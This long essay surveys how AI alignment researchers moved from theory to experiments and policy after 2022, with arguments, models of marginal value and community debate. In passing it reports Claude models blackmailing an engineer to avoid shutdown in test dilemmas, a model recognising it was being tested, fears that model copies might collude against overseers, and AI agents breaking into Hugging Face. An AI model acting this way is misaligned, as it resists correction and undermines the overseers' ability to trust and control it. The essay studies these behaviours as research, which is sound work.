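Wentworth imagined two newcomers who each get a few months of training or a short grant. Alice works on how to make an AI reveal what it knows, even when people cannot check its answers. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other and a person judges. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has modest results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is producing something, though it is hard to measure whether his work makes survival more likely. If this happens across a whole field, most people end up on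 easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Peter Barnett's career resembles Alice's, since he went from Soares's theory project to MIRI's technical governance team. Kwa left the same project to do experiments. If such cases are common, theory would have lost people after 2022 even without Yudkowsky's essays, the FTX collapse or ChatGPT, because theorists are more likely than experimenters to end a year without results. But theory was just as hard before 2022, so its difficulty alone cannot explain the timing of the change.

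Wentworth thought AI companies select ideas in a similar way. In his example, a chief executive called Sam wants to build AGI first and also needs a safety strategy. Sam will prefer whichever of two rival thinkers, Eliezer and Paul, has views that are easier to reconcile with going ahead.

He also thought many people avoid hard problems without properly trying them. His third newcomer, Carol, is working on Alice's problem when she realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People would then be unable to notice a failure, learn from it or train the AI to avoid it. Carol briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as that her work will help with near-term AIs, which can solve the harder problem later. Wentworth admitted he was speculating about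 other people's thinking and apologised for being unfair to them.

His remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blamed the reliance on effective altruist student clubs, which brought in fairly typical science undergraduates. A physics doctoral student replied that they would gladly do underpaid work for an ambitious theorist while learning the subject, but the only route they knew of was applying to MATS, which they feared would steer them toward easy problems instead of important ones. More recruiting would not help students like this one unless theorists also had the time and money to take them on.

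Two reviewers later disagreed about the essay's value. One found its account of how people avoid hard problems insightful. The other said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible preference for solvable problems.

### Whether easy problems lead to hard ones

In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, compared Wentworth with the language researchers who had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers. These critics had a point, since the networks often failed at simple reasoning, but they were wrong to conclude that the networks were no progress at all towards real intelligence. Gao argued that progress on a hard problem often does not look like work on its core, and that a field can produce mostly useless work and still advance quickly.

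Wentworth replied that he could accept a field in which 90% of the work was bad, but he worried that the bad work in alignment was also the most popular. He asked whether a piece of research would still be relevant once other people had solved the rest of the problem in ways nobody can yet predict, and he thought most experimental work would not be.

Gao answered that AI researchers had also overlooked the work that turned out to matter most. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed the paper that showed how predictably language models improve with scale. At the time it was unclear whether GPT-2, which wrote stories about unicorns, was a first step towards AGI or a passing amusement. He thought interpretability was in the same position and could prove to be either the method that works or a dead end.

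The two were close to agreement on interpretability. Wentworth thought interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. MIRI had closed its agent foundations team for a similar reason. Someone who expects AGI within a few years can object that almost any research aimed at deep understanding will take too long, whether it uses mathematics or experiments.

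Another reader objected that theorists have no reliable way to find out that they are going wrong. The reader quoted Connor Leahy, a co-founder of Conjecture, who had said that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning "without regular contact with reality". A third reader thought that Wentworth's own research was an exception. Wentworth studies whether different minds arrive at the same concepts because those concepts suit the world. The reader cited an experiment in which neural networks still had similar internal representations on unfamiliar data. The critic replied that this supported only an early step in the theory. Wentworth's plan also requires an advanced AI to rely on such concepts so heavily that people could find its goal and replace it.

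Some readers pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. One noted that this makes it hard for funders to tell whether a theorist like Alice needs more time or is stuck.

Another researcher thought Alice had given up too soon. This researcher believed that the theoretical objections to her approach and Bob's were far from proofs that they could not work, and that a combination of imperfect methods might still succeed.

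### Kosoy on the damage from MIRI's defeat

Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whom MIRI had previously supported, named a cause that Wentworth had left out. She wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach like agent foundations was doomed.

At least one LessWrong user argued that MIRI's decision not to fund technical research should count against less popular approaches in general, because MIRI had money and a long record in the field. Another user agreed that MIRI's own work was unlikely to succeed but saw no reason to extend that judgement to all of agent foundations.

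Kosoy also thought that extreme pessimism discourages people and tempts them to reason that if MIRI is right they are doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it is wrong. Yudkowsky's April 2022 essay had warned against choosing beliefs this way. People who assume MIRI is wrong for this reason can dismiss its arguments for theory along with its forecast. MIRI's pessimism may therefore have reduced support for theory among people who rejected the forecast as well as those who accepted it.

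Kosoy attributed some of MIRI's failure to MIRI itself. She thought it had made solid contributions but had been something of an echo chamber, was poorly organised, and out of hubris had paid too little attention to earlier research in other fields. If so, MIRI's failure is weaker evidence about whether theory can succeed than many people assumed. Kosoy has a personal stake in agent foundations and gave no figures, so the effect she described is plausible, but its size is unclear from her comment.

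### Ngo's argument that alignment research sped up AI

Richard Ngo made a more serious accusation than Wentworth's, arguing in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers had played a major part in building the AI they feared. In 2023 he had advised newcomers to start with experiments. He also criticised his own conduct while working at DeepMind and OpenAI.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano and others saw this as a first step towards supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors. It also made language models far more useful. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

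Several researchers motivated by alignment also worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could search the internet. They hoped that letting a model look things up would make it more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, helped start the company's first large language model and then led the development of a chatbot that became important for Gemini. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant, the forerunner of Claude, as a way of tackling alignment directly.

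Some of these researchers justified moving fast with an argument about computing power. If developers reach a given level of AI sooner, they will have fewer computers to run it on, so AI will pass through the most dangerous stage more slowly. Ngo replied that the argument's proponents treat the supply of computers as fixed, whereas ChatGPT drew enormous investment into building more. According to a figure he cites, AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. One defender of the argument conceded that such investment could undermine it, but still thought that starting with fewer computers would slow the final stage.

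Nobody knows how much time was lost. One critic of Ngo's essay guessed that the safety community had brought advanced AI forward by two to four years at most. If the true figure is two years and AGI would otherwise have been ten years away, then under the assumptions behind Linch's arithmetic about buying time, a field of 300 researchers would lose as much work as if 60 of them were gone for the whole decade.

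Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI on tasks that are hard for people to check, said he would have made the same choices as Christiano and should change course if those choices had made things worse. He doubted they had. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly do not, he wrote, and they reason in words that people can monitor. They could also have turned out to be nearly useless for investigating how AI systems behave, but they did not. Ngo attributed most of these outcomes to luck.

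Ngo was not confident that speeding up AI had been bad overall, because he thought nobody could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He was more confident that people had used such calculations to excuse work they wanted to do anyway. Another commenter objected that the size of the harm matters when judging whether a whole strategy failed. This seems right, because the people Ngo criticised had never denied that their work might speed up AI, but thought the benefits would be larger.

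Readers corrected some of Ngo's evidence. After learning that OpenAI had held back the paper on scale for about six months, he withdrew his claim that Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, had been unwilling to delay it. Beth Barnes pointed out that the comparison between large and small models probably exaggerated the benefit of human feedback, because the smaller model had been trained on the preferences of the people who judged it. Ngo agreed that this could greatly reduce the difference.

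Others disputed Ngo's wider theory of "pessimization", his word for people's tendency to bring about the opposite of what they say they want. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a critique of his earlier writing on the idea, argues that ordinary causes of failure explain most such cases in activist movements without a special concept.

Jan Kulveit thought Ngo was asking for sacrifices most people would not keep making. In early 2023 his research group in Prague noticed several obvious ways to make language models more capable, including letting them write out their reasoning. It published none of them and worked on the theory of agents instead. The group got almost no credit for its restraint, and for some time it struggled to raise money and keep its staff.

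Most of the work Ngo describes was complete before the pessimists' essays had any effect, and OpenAI had released WebGPT before 2022, so that work is not evidence that the later move from theory to experiments sped up AI. But Ngo thinks the pattern is continuing. He expects research on supervising AI to produce training data for more capable models, and he thinks an AI trained to do alignment research will be almost as good at ordinary AI research.

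### What the experiments have found

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that good behaviour learned in training might not carry over to new conditions. Researchers at Anthropic, including Hubinger, have since tested a limited version of this claim. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could reach a goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained copies of the model on different kinds of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved.

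| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Refusing to do wrong in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing and giving ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% or less |

In the training examples behind the last result, Claude only gives advice to a person who asks for it, whereas in the test Claude itself has to act. Even so, this training worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. It also did best on a broader check for bad behaviour, where the training that resembled the test had not improved results. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers cut a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the principles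 Claude is supposed to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs.

The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit its principles better. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

These results support Christiano's view that researchers can learn something useful from experiments on current models. They do not answer Yudkowsky's main worry, that AIs will be able to defeat their overseers and hide what they want. It is still unclear whether work on the more tractable problems, which Wentworth criticized, will help solve the hard ones.

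They also show how a test can mislead the people who rely on it. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described a related problem in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to score a perfect 0% on tests for misalignment, but Anthropic's interpretability researchers found that it had recognised when someone was testing it.

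Nanda told this story to explain why his team had turned to more practical uses of interpretability. The change matters for the argument between Wentworth and Gao because both had hoped the field might lead to a deep understanding of AI. Marks wrote in his reply to Ngo that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and much of its progress illusory.

Anthropic has continued to work on how training generalises. In May 2026 it published a method for teaching a model the content of its written principles before alignment training. The method helps the later training generalise better.

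Even Marks told Ngo that today's AIs do not take over because they are incapable of it, not because of alignment training. He expected the outcome to depend later on things such as defences against cyberattacks, the safeguards around each model, and how inclined the models were to take over. The experiments have made current models behave better, but the training has not yet had its hardest test, on models capable of taking over.

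### What theory has produced

Ngo has become more hopeful about agent foundations as he has lost faith in mainstream alignment research. In his discussion with Marks, he named Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both formerly of MIRI, among a few people making very important progress. He wanted to use a better understanding of agents to align AIs that developers build by the usual methods, and did not expect the theory to replace neural networks.

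Ngo found it hard to explain why he thought the progress was important, and did not cite a particular result. Marks suspected that Ngo was overestimating his ability to recognise good theory without practical tests. Funders have the same problem with Alice. Ngo's opinion carries some weight because he started out in a very different kind of research, but a sceptic has little to check it against.

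Another commenter listed work that connects theory with neural networks. One study used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an AI chooses whether to cooperate with a copy of itself. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because refusing earns more whatever the copy does and the AI's choice cannot cause the copy's choice. But two identical players who reason this way both refuse, and each earns less than if both had cooperated. After training on such games, the Chinese language model Kimi favoured causal decision theory more than before.

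This question matters in practice because companies run many copies of the same model. Ngo worried that copies of Claude might cooperate against the people overseeing them. Theorists can work out which ways of reasoning would lead copies to cooperate, and experimenters can test which of these a model has learned. The study has the empirical grounding that Wentworth's critics found missing, but it does not show that anyone can control what an advanced AI learns.

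Christiano has also gone back to theory at ARC, where his work on neural networks is closer to the models that companies build than most of MIRI's old programme was. Ngo, who had not studied this work closely, feared that companies might use it to make AI more capable, as they had used human feedback. In contrast, a commenter on an earlier part of *What just happened?* praised MIRI for choosing a plan that "failed gracefully". MIRI wanted to understand agents before building anything powerful, so it had not created a dangerous machine when its attempt to understand them failed.

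Funding for this kind of work is still limited, but it continues. One commenter estimated that Kulveit's group had received about $2 million, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more recently from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Kulveit said that the group's funding had increased in 2026 and that it was growing reasonably fast.

AI could also speed up theoretical work. Soares's guess that agent foundations would need a century was based on the pace of human researchers, so it becomes a weaker reason to give up as AI does more of the mathematics. But Demski thinks the main obstacle is confusion about basic concepts, and a proof helps only after someone has worked out what to prove.

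Researchers disagree about whether to train AI to help with those concepts. Marks hopes that each generation of AI will help people make the next one safe. In the replies to Ngo, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI called the case for improving AI's conceptual research very tenuous and wanted people to stop trying to improve it. The same abilities could help companies build more powerful AI, which would shorten the time available for theory.

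Another commenter argued for supporting theory even if most of it fails. Companies have to fix obvious problems, because a badly behaved product costs them money and attracts regulators. They have much less reason to work on problems that are hard to see or explain, so a researcher who starts on these early adds work nobody else would have done. A respondent agreed that researchers probably make less difference on obvious problems than they expect, but pointed out that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on it without being obvious enough for the world to pause until someone has solved it.

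### What governance has achieved

Government testing is the outcome safety researchers can most plausibly claim some credit for. Christiano and other safety researchers helped staff the American and British institutes that test advanced AI. Irving joined the British one, partly because he was uneasy that safety work at companies also sped up AI. Marks named both institutes among the places where he thought people could do much more good than by speeding up their preferred AI company. But the political interest that followed ChatGPT probably did more than the researchers to create the institutes, and testing a model does not by itself stop a company from releasing it.

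A second outcome is legal pressure on companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Larsen's Center for AI Policy had wanted to make developers liable for extreme harm, and the lawsuit has a similar aim, but its most obvious cause was the break-in. Safety advocates had warned about such events for years, which may have made officials readier to act, but nobody can say how much.

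Diplomacy has come closest to MIRI's main goal. According to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China in September 2026 and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. After the two presidents met in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were necessary, but gave no details. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary described an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. None of this halts the development of more powerful AI, and both governments had their own reasons to want fewer accidents.

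Policy work can also speed up AI. Ngo noted that safety advocates in Washington had worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas, and that some governance specialists were considering a large European AI project because they liked European values. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists current strategies that seem likely to repeat earlier mistakes, starting with trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously. Officials might then want to build it, a reaction Habryka had feared from AI developers.

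## Whether pessimism was a good reason to change work

Results since 2024 cannot settle whether people reasoned well when they changed jobs in 2022 and 2023, because nobody had seen those results then. A researcher thinking of leaving theory at the time could read several essays predicting failure, knew how slowly the work was going and, from spring 2023, could see politicians taking an interest in AI. Later writing is still relevant if it contains an argument that somebody could have made then.

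### A low chance of success and a low marginal value

An essay predicting that alignment will fail is about the overall chance of success, but readers choosing a job need to know how much difference they would make in each one they could take. A doctor may save more lives on a ward where most patients die than on one where almost everyone recovers.

A simple model separates the two quantities. Researchers could solve alignment during a long delay in AI development, or they could solve it without one. Let g be the chance of a long delay, s₁ the chance of solving alignment if there is one, and s₀ the chance if there isn't. The overall chance of success is

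g × s₁ + (1 − g) × s₀.

A pessimist might put g at 5%, s₁ at 30% and s₀ at 2%. The route through a delay then contributes 1.5 percentage points and the route without one contributes 1.9, for a total of 3.4%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the three.

Raising g, the chance of a delay, by one percentage point adds 0.28 points to the chance of success, because a delay raises the chance of solving alignment from 2% to 30%. Raising s₁, the chance of solving alignment if there is a delay, by one point adds only 0.05 points, because the research matters only if the delay happens, and that has a 5% chance. Raising s₀, the chance of solving alignment without a delay, by one point adds 0.95 points, because there is a 95% chance of no delay.

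A percentage point may be much harder to gain in s₀, so it doesn't follow that everyone should work on it. A one-point gain would raise s₀ by half, from 2% to 3%, but would only take s₁ from 30% to 31%. Yudkowsky's measure of dignity suggests a fairer comparison, in which each person doubles the odds of one of the three. The table gives the resulting gains in percentage points, first for the original numbers and then for someone who thinks a delay would help much less.

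| What improves | One extra point, s₁ = 30% | Odds doubled, s₁ = 30% | One extra point, s₁ = 5% | Odds doubled, s₁ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a long delay (g) | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Chance of success with a delay (s₁) | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Chance of success without one (s₀) | 0.95 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 1.83 |

With s₁ at 30%, the three doublings are worth fairly similar amounts, so a person's talents could easily determine which one they should work on. With s₁ at 5%, doubling the odds of a quick solution is worth about 13 times as much as doubling the odds of a delay. Someone therefore has a good reason to work on delay if they think researchers need more time, but very little reason if they think researchers would fail even with more time, although people with either view might call themselves pessimists.

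In the model, pessimism about a quick solution can also be a good reason to change work. Assume again that a person could double the odds of either a quick solution or a delay, with s₁ still at 30%. If s₀ is 10%, working on a quick solution is nearly nine times as valuable as working on a delay. At 2% it is only 1.4 times as valuable, and at 0.1% working on a delay is about 14 times as valuable. Readers who accepted Yudkowsky's estimate of roughly zero had a much stronger case for leaving ordinary safety research than readers who only thought failure was likely.

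Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought humanity had a much better chance of avoiding an AI takeover than Yudkowsky did. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he put the chance above 10% even if the safety field stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. He argued that AI of roughly human level might be easy to align, and that developers could use fairly simple checks, such as training some AIs to argue that others are dangerous. He acknowledged that it was easy to name ways each of these could fail.

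Karnofsky also criticised people who thought that almost nothing mattered except buying time and finding rare, brilliant researchers. In his experience, successful projects look terrible from close up but can still work, as a bed net with holes can still prevent malaria. He thought better monitoring, security, public communication and alignment research would each improve the odds somewhat. He suspected that some people preferred the narrower view because it excused them from dealing with regulators and publicity. That suspicion fits a theorist who kept doing theory better than it fits MIRI, which took up work with regulators and the public.

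Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that across a range of assumptions, high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If every future century is as dangerous as this one, surviving this one gives humanity only a little more time. This argument has less force for people who think most of the danger comes from the first superintelligent AI and would largely pass if that AI were aligned.

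### How delay and research depend on each other

In the model, the value of raising s₁ is proportional to g, the chance of a long delay. If g rises from 5% to 20%, an extra point on s₁ becomes four times as valuable. The value of a delay likewise depends on research, so if everyone in the field moved into policy, any delay they won would be less useful.

Ladish had made a similar point in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He expected any workable plan to need several things to go right, and thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others would probably fail. This differs from pretending a comfortable assumption is true, which Yudkowsky had warned against. A theorist can prepare for a delay they think has a 5% chance of happening, as long as they count their work as useful in only 5% of cases.

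One reader of that post expected that a hundred people who each followed this advice without a shared leader would work at cross-purposes. Another pointed out that a losing player's position may not be as bad as it looks, in which case ordinary sensible moves are better than gambling on one card. For a researcher in 2022, that would have meant giving some weight to the possibility that Yudkowsky was wrong and not choosing a job that made sense only if he was right.

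Some research helps whether or not there is a delay. If it adds one point to both s₁ and s₀, it adds one point to the overall chance of success, whatever g is. The difficult choice is between research that produces results quickly and research that needs decades. With the original values of s₁ and s₀, doubling the odds of success during a delay becomes better than quick research once the chance of a long delay passes about 11%.

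### Slow research and short deadlines

Before the essays of 2022, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied when people should do different kinds of work on large risks. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord (2014) gave a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. People who study a distant danger may pick the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. He thought this could easily make specific research less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done closer to the danger.

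In the meantime, Ord favoured work that would improve the field's direction, skills and size, because the benefits would build up over the years. But he also saw a reason to begin some research early. Deep research may have to be done in sequence, just as builders must finish the ninth storey of a skyscraper before they start the tenth. He called this effect serial depth, and was less certain about it than about the others he described.

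Soares thought it was crucial that some alignment work has to be done in sequence. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagined that the problem needs 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, but the remaining 100 form four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. The work takes at least 25 years, however many researchers join. If AGI is 26 years away, they have just enough time, but they will fail if anything brings it forward by two years.

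When Ord wrote, surveys of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. By autumn 2023, the median among MIRI's researchers was nine years. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. A project that needs 25 years then has a 56% chance of finishing before AGI arrives if the median is 30 years, but a 15% chance if the median is nine. A three-year project's chance drops only from 93% to 79%.

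On these assumptions, shorter timelines reduce the long project's expected value by about three quarters and the short one's by about 15%. This is a sound reason to move from theory to experiments, even for someone who still believes in the theory, as long as they trust the estimate of when AGI will arrive. MIRI's researchers disagreed about that estimate.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to prepare for AI that arrives early, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how difficult a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth as much effort in total.

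Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Their median estimates made the early case only 0.22 times as likely as the later one. But they also estimated that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later case would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable despite its lower probability. When he assumed instead that work done now attracts more work later, work on the later case was about 50% more valuable.

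Only five to eight people gave each estimate, and their answers about resources ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was vastly better and that the field should pursue both. His argument also depends on how many people already do each kind of work. In 2015 it favoured preparing for early AI because few people were doing so. After 2022 a large share of newcomers prepared for early AI, so the same reasoning gave less support to joining them and more to staying in theory.

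In 2023, a theorist who expected AGI later than most people argued that if all funders agree on its likely date and each pays for the few projects that matter most by then, a project that would help in 30 years but not in 10 gets nothing, even if the funders have the date right. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, has since argued that nobody has enough evidence to pin the date down, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the whole community's portfolio than for one person's plans. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) likewise separates the chance of each date from what work would achieve if that date proved right.

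Theorists also may not have to finish their theories themselves. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that capable AI could take over even a hopelessly incomplete line of research. People can direct an AI towards an idea only if they already partly understand it, and otherwise they have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. He thought this applied particularly to agent foundations. Anyone could have made this argument in 2022, when Larsen and his co-authors already expected AI systems to help with research shortly before AGI.

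One reader agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory was better than none, but thought short timelines would make such work about ten times less useful. Working on theory in the last years before AGI would take people away from work on current models or policy, and a mistaken theory might lead the AI in the wrong direction. The reader also wondered whether theorists liked the argument because it let them carry on as before.

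If an unfinished project keeps a tenth of its value, the fall in the median from 30 years to nine reduces the 25-year project's expected value by a little over 60%, instead of about three quarters. The reply therefore weakens the timing argument but does not overturn it. It would weaken the argument more if AI could complete most of the work.

Somebody also has to put the AI to work on theory. In the discussion of Nesov's post, one reader warned that AI companies would not spend their computing power on research their leaders did not respect, so theorists should try harder to make their work credible. Wentworth replied that outsiders could use the models sold to the public, which were nearly as good as the best. Another reader doubted that outsiders could afford enough computing power to keep up.

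The AI might also be untrustworthy, which is the problem the theory is meant to solve. Another reader concluded that, if AI assistance is coming soon, theorists should concentrate on ways to tell whether an approach works. People who can recognise a correct answer can make some use of an AI they don't fully trust. On this view, a theorist with a few years left would do better to work out what conditions a solution must meet than to develop one possible solution as far as they can.

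### How many independent judgements there were

Few people who changed jobs had examined every step of the pessimists' case, so many of them relied partly on how widely informed people seemed to accept it. How much weight this agreement deserved depends on how those people had reached their views.

Suppose ten people study the problem separately, and each one's pessimism is enough evidence to double the odds that the pessimistic view is right. Together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A reader who first gave the view a 1% chance should now give it about 91%. But if one person studies the problem and the other nine repeat that person's conclusion, the odds only double, and the reader should give the view about 2%.

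An information cascade can make the second case look like the first. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how one forms. Ames says a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have dismissed the claim, but takes it seriously because two people now believe it. Douglas and Entin then believe it too, because they can't imagine that all their friends are wrong. All five now believe the dump is dangerous, but at most one of them, Ames, had any evidence.

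Each of these people can be acting rationally, because someone with no information of their own may do well to follow people who seem to have some. But later observers make a mistake if they count all five as independent evidence. Kuran and Sunstein add that such a belief can be fragile, since a small piece of news may outweigh the little evidence behind it.

In an availability cascade, a danger seems more likely the more people hear about it, because they tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Some people also express agreement to win approval or avoid criticism, so others hear about the danger even more. A striking event usually starts the process. Kuran and Sunstein note that small communities can have their own cascades, and that members of these communities may still end up closer to the truth than society at large.

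Yudkowsky's April essay could have been the striking event in this case. Within two weeks, another LessWrong writer had published a guide to confronting doom. Readers who came across the subject every few days were reminded of it more often without necessarily seeing more evidence.

There are also direct signs that people deferred to others. In a later discussion of government action on AI, one person recalled spending several years recruiting for a secret research programme without knowing even the basic facts about it. The recruiter had trusted a colleague, who had trusted Yudkowsky. The recruiter now thought that many earnest young people in effective altruism couldn't tell which research was making progress, so they chose their work by noticing whom others admired. Deference can also lead people to leave a programme, though this recruiter's example is about joining one.

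People could also defer to MIRI's decision to stop funding agent foundations. When a LessWrong user cited it against other neglected approaches, someone replied that anyone who could not defend MIRI's conclusion without mentioning MIRI should trust it much less. The person who replied was hopeful about several newer mathematical approaches and, as far as they knew, Yudkowsky and Soares had not been following most of them.

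The closure was some evidence, because MIRI had the money to continue and chose not to. But it resulted largely from Yudkowsky's and Soares's pessimism, which readers already knew about from the 2022 essays. Anyone who treated the essays and the closure as separate evidence was counting much of the same judgement twice.

Silence can also make agreement look wider than it is. Kwa had kept many of his disagreements with Soares to himself, so anyone who assumed that the whole team shared Soares's views would have been wrong.

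Many people also thought for themselves. Christiano had read the same arguments and rejected the central ones. Even the few MIRI researchers who answered the 2021 survey disagreed widely about the risk. Kwa left theory after trying it for a year, Hubinger wanted to be near models that had become worth studying, and Levin had changed his mind about how much governance work could achieve.

These people had good reasons of their own to change jobs, but their moves add little to the evidence that alignment will fail. A theorist who wants quicker feedback would want it whether the risk of failure was high or low. The departure of ten people from theory in 2023 might have reflected three or fewer independent judgements that it was hopeless. Three would multiply the odds by eight, raising a reader's estimate from 1% to about 7%.

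Newcomers were probably the most exposed to a cascade, since they had the least experience with which to judge what they heard. They would have learned more from other people's reasons than from their estimates. The theorist who wanted funders to support slower projects was reluctant to give a probability for AGI, partly because a bare number is easy to copy and doesn't show the reasoning behind it.

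### The pessimists' record on policy

Political events were an early test of the pessimists' judgement. In the summer of 2022 Soares dismissed global regulation, and within eighteen months the US Senate held a forum on the worst risks from AI.

In the discussion where the recruiter described trusting Yudkowsky indirectly, another participant accused the pessimists of being far too gloomy about governance before ChatGPT. The participant said that they and others had predicted this mistake, including in conversations with Yudkowsky. They wanted the pessimists to conclude that they relied too heavily on their own detailed models of the world, and to become less confident about doom and about a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

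The recruiter admitted having been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, but said nobody yet knew how much pessimism had been warranted, since governments might still do useless or catastrophically harmful things. The recruiter still stood by their main objection from those years, that people were seeking influence without knowing what to ask for once they had it. But the episode had taught the recruiter to put less trust in Yudkowsky's claims about how the world works when he did not back them with a clear explanation.

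The pessimists underestimated how quickly politicians would take an interest, but nothing that happened by the end of 2024 disproved their prediction that regulation would not be enough to prevent a disaster. Few people foresaw ChatGPT's effect on politics, so failing to foresee it is not by itself evidence of bad reasoning. But readers in 2022 could have weighed Soares's view against Christiano's, which was more hopeful about ordinary policy.

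A forecast about policy can also affect the outcome, because people who think policy work is hopeless don't try it. One participant in a related argument said that the AI safety community had worked very hard to bring about the government action of 2023 and should do more of this work. Another answered that China had regulated recommendation algorithms in March 2022, although fears of extinction had much less influence there. If governments would have acted anyway, the pessimists' earlier neglect of policy did less harm.

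It is harder to judge how far the mistake should lower confidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's technical arguments. They reached both conclusions largely by reasoning from their own picture of the world, so an error in one is some evidence against the other, but fairly weak evidence, because senators' reaction to a chatbot reveals little about whether an AI's goals will survive a large increase in its abilities.

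The mistake bears more directly on the value of theory. If the pessimists underestimated the chance of a long delay, they also undervalued research that needs one. In the model, raising g from 5% to 15% makes an extra point on s₁ three times as valuable. With the original values, it also makes slow research more valuable than quick research when people can double the odds of either. MIRI closed its agent foundations team after becoming more hopeful about an international halt, although that hope, taken alone, was a reason to keep the team.

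MIRI's position was still consistent if its leaders thought agent foundations would add very little to the chance of success even during a halt. They hoped people with enhanced intelligence would use the time instead. They also still considered a halt very unlikely, so they could have raised g without bringing it near the point where slow research becomes the better choice. But in 2022 Soares still saw some value in a larger theoretical effort.

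### What a closed team costs to rebuild

People who were unsure had a reason to prefer choices they could undo. A researcher who spends a few years in government can often return to research, as Christiano did. A disbanded team is harder to rebuild, because its members find other jobs and newcomers need people to learn from.

New theorists also seem to develop slowly, judging by the year Soares's group spent at MIRI. A funder starting from nothing would probably wait several years for a productive team.

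If rebuilding a closed team takes three years and starts when governments begin an agreed pause, the team will have two productive years in a five-year pause and 17 in a 20-year pause. Closing a team therefore does the most damage if the pause is short, and a short pause seems easiest to obtain.

Keeping a team in reserve also costs money. Suppose it takes five years of the team's pay to keep it together until a pause might begin. If the chance of a pause is 5%, this saves an average of 0.15 years of the team's work, so a year of theory during the pause would have to be worth about 33 times as much as a year's pay spent elsewhere. If the chance is 20%, the figure falls to about eight. If research during a pause were worth 5 to 10 times as much, as Larsen and his co-authors had guessed for the last year before AGI, the reserve could be worth paying for at 20% but not at 5%. Any useful discoveries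 the team made while waiting would make the reserve more worthwhile.

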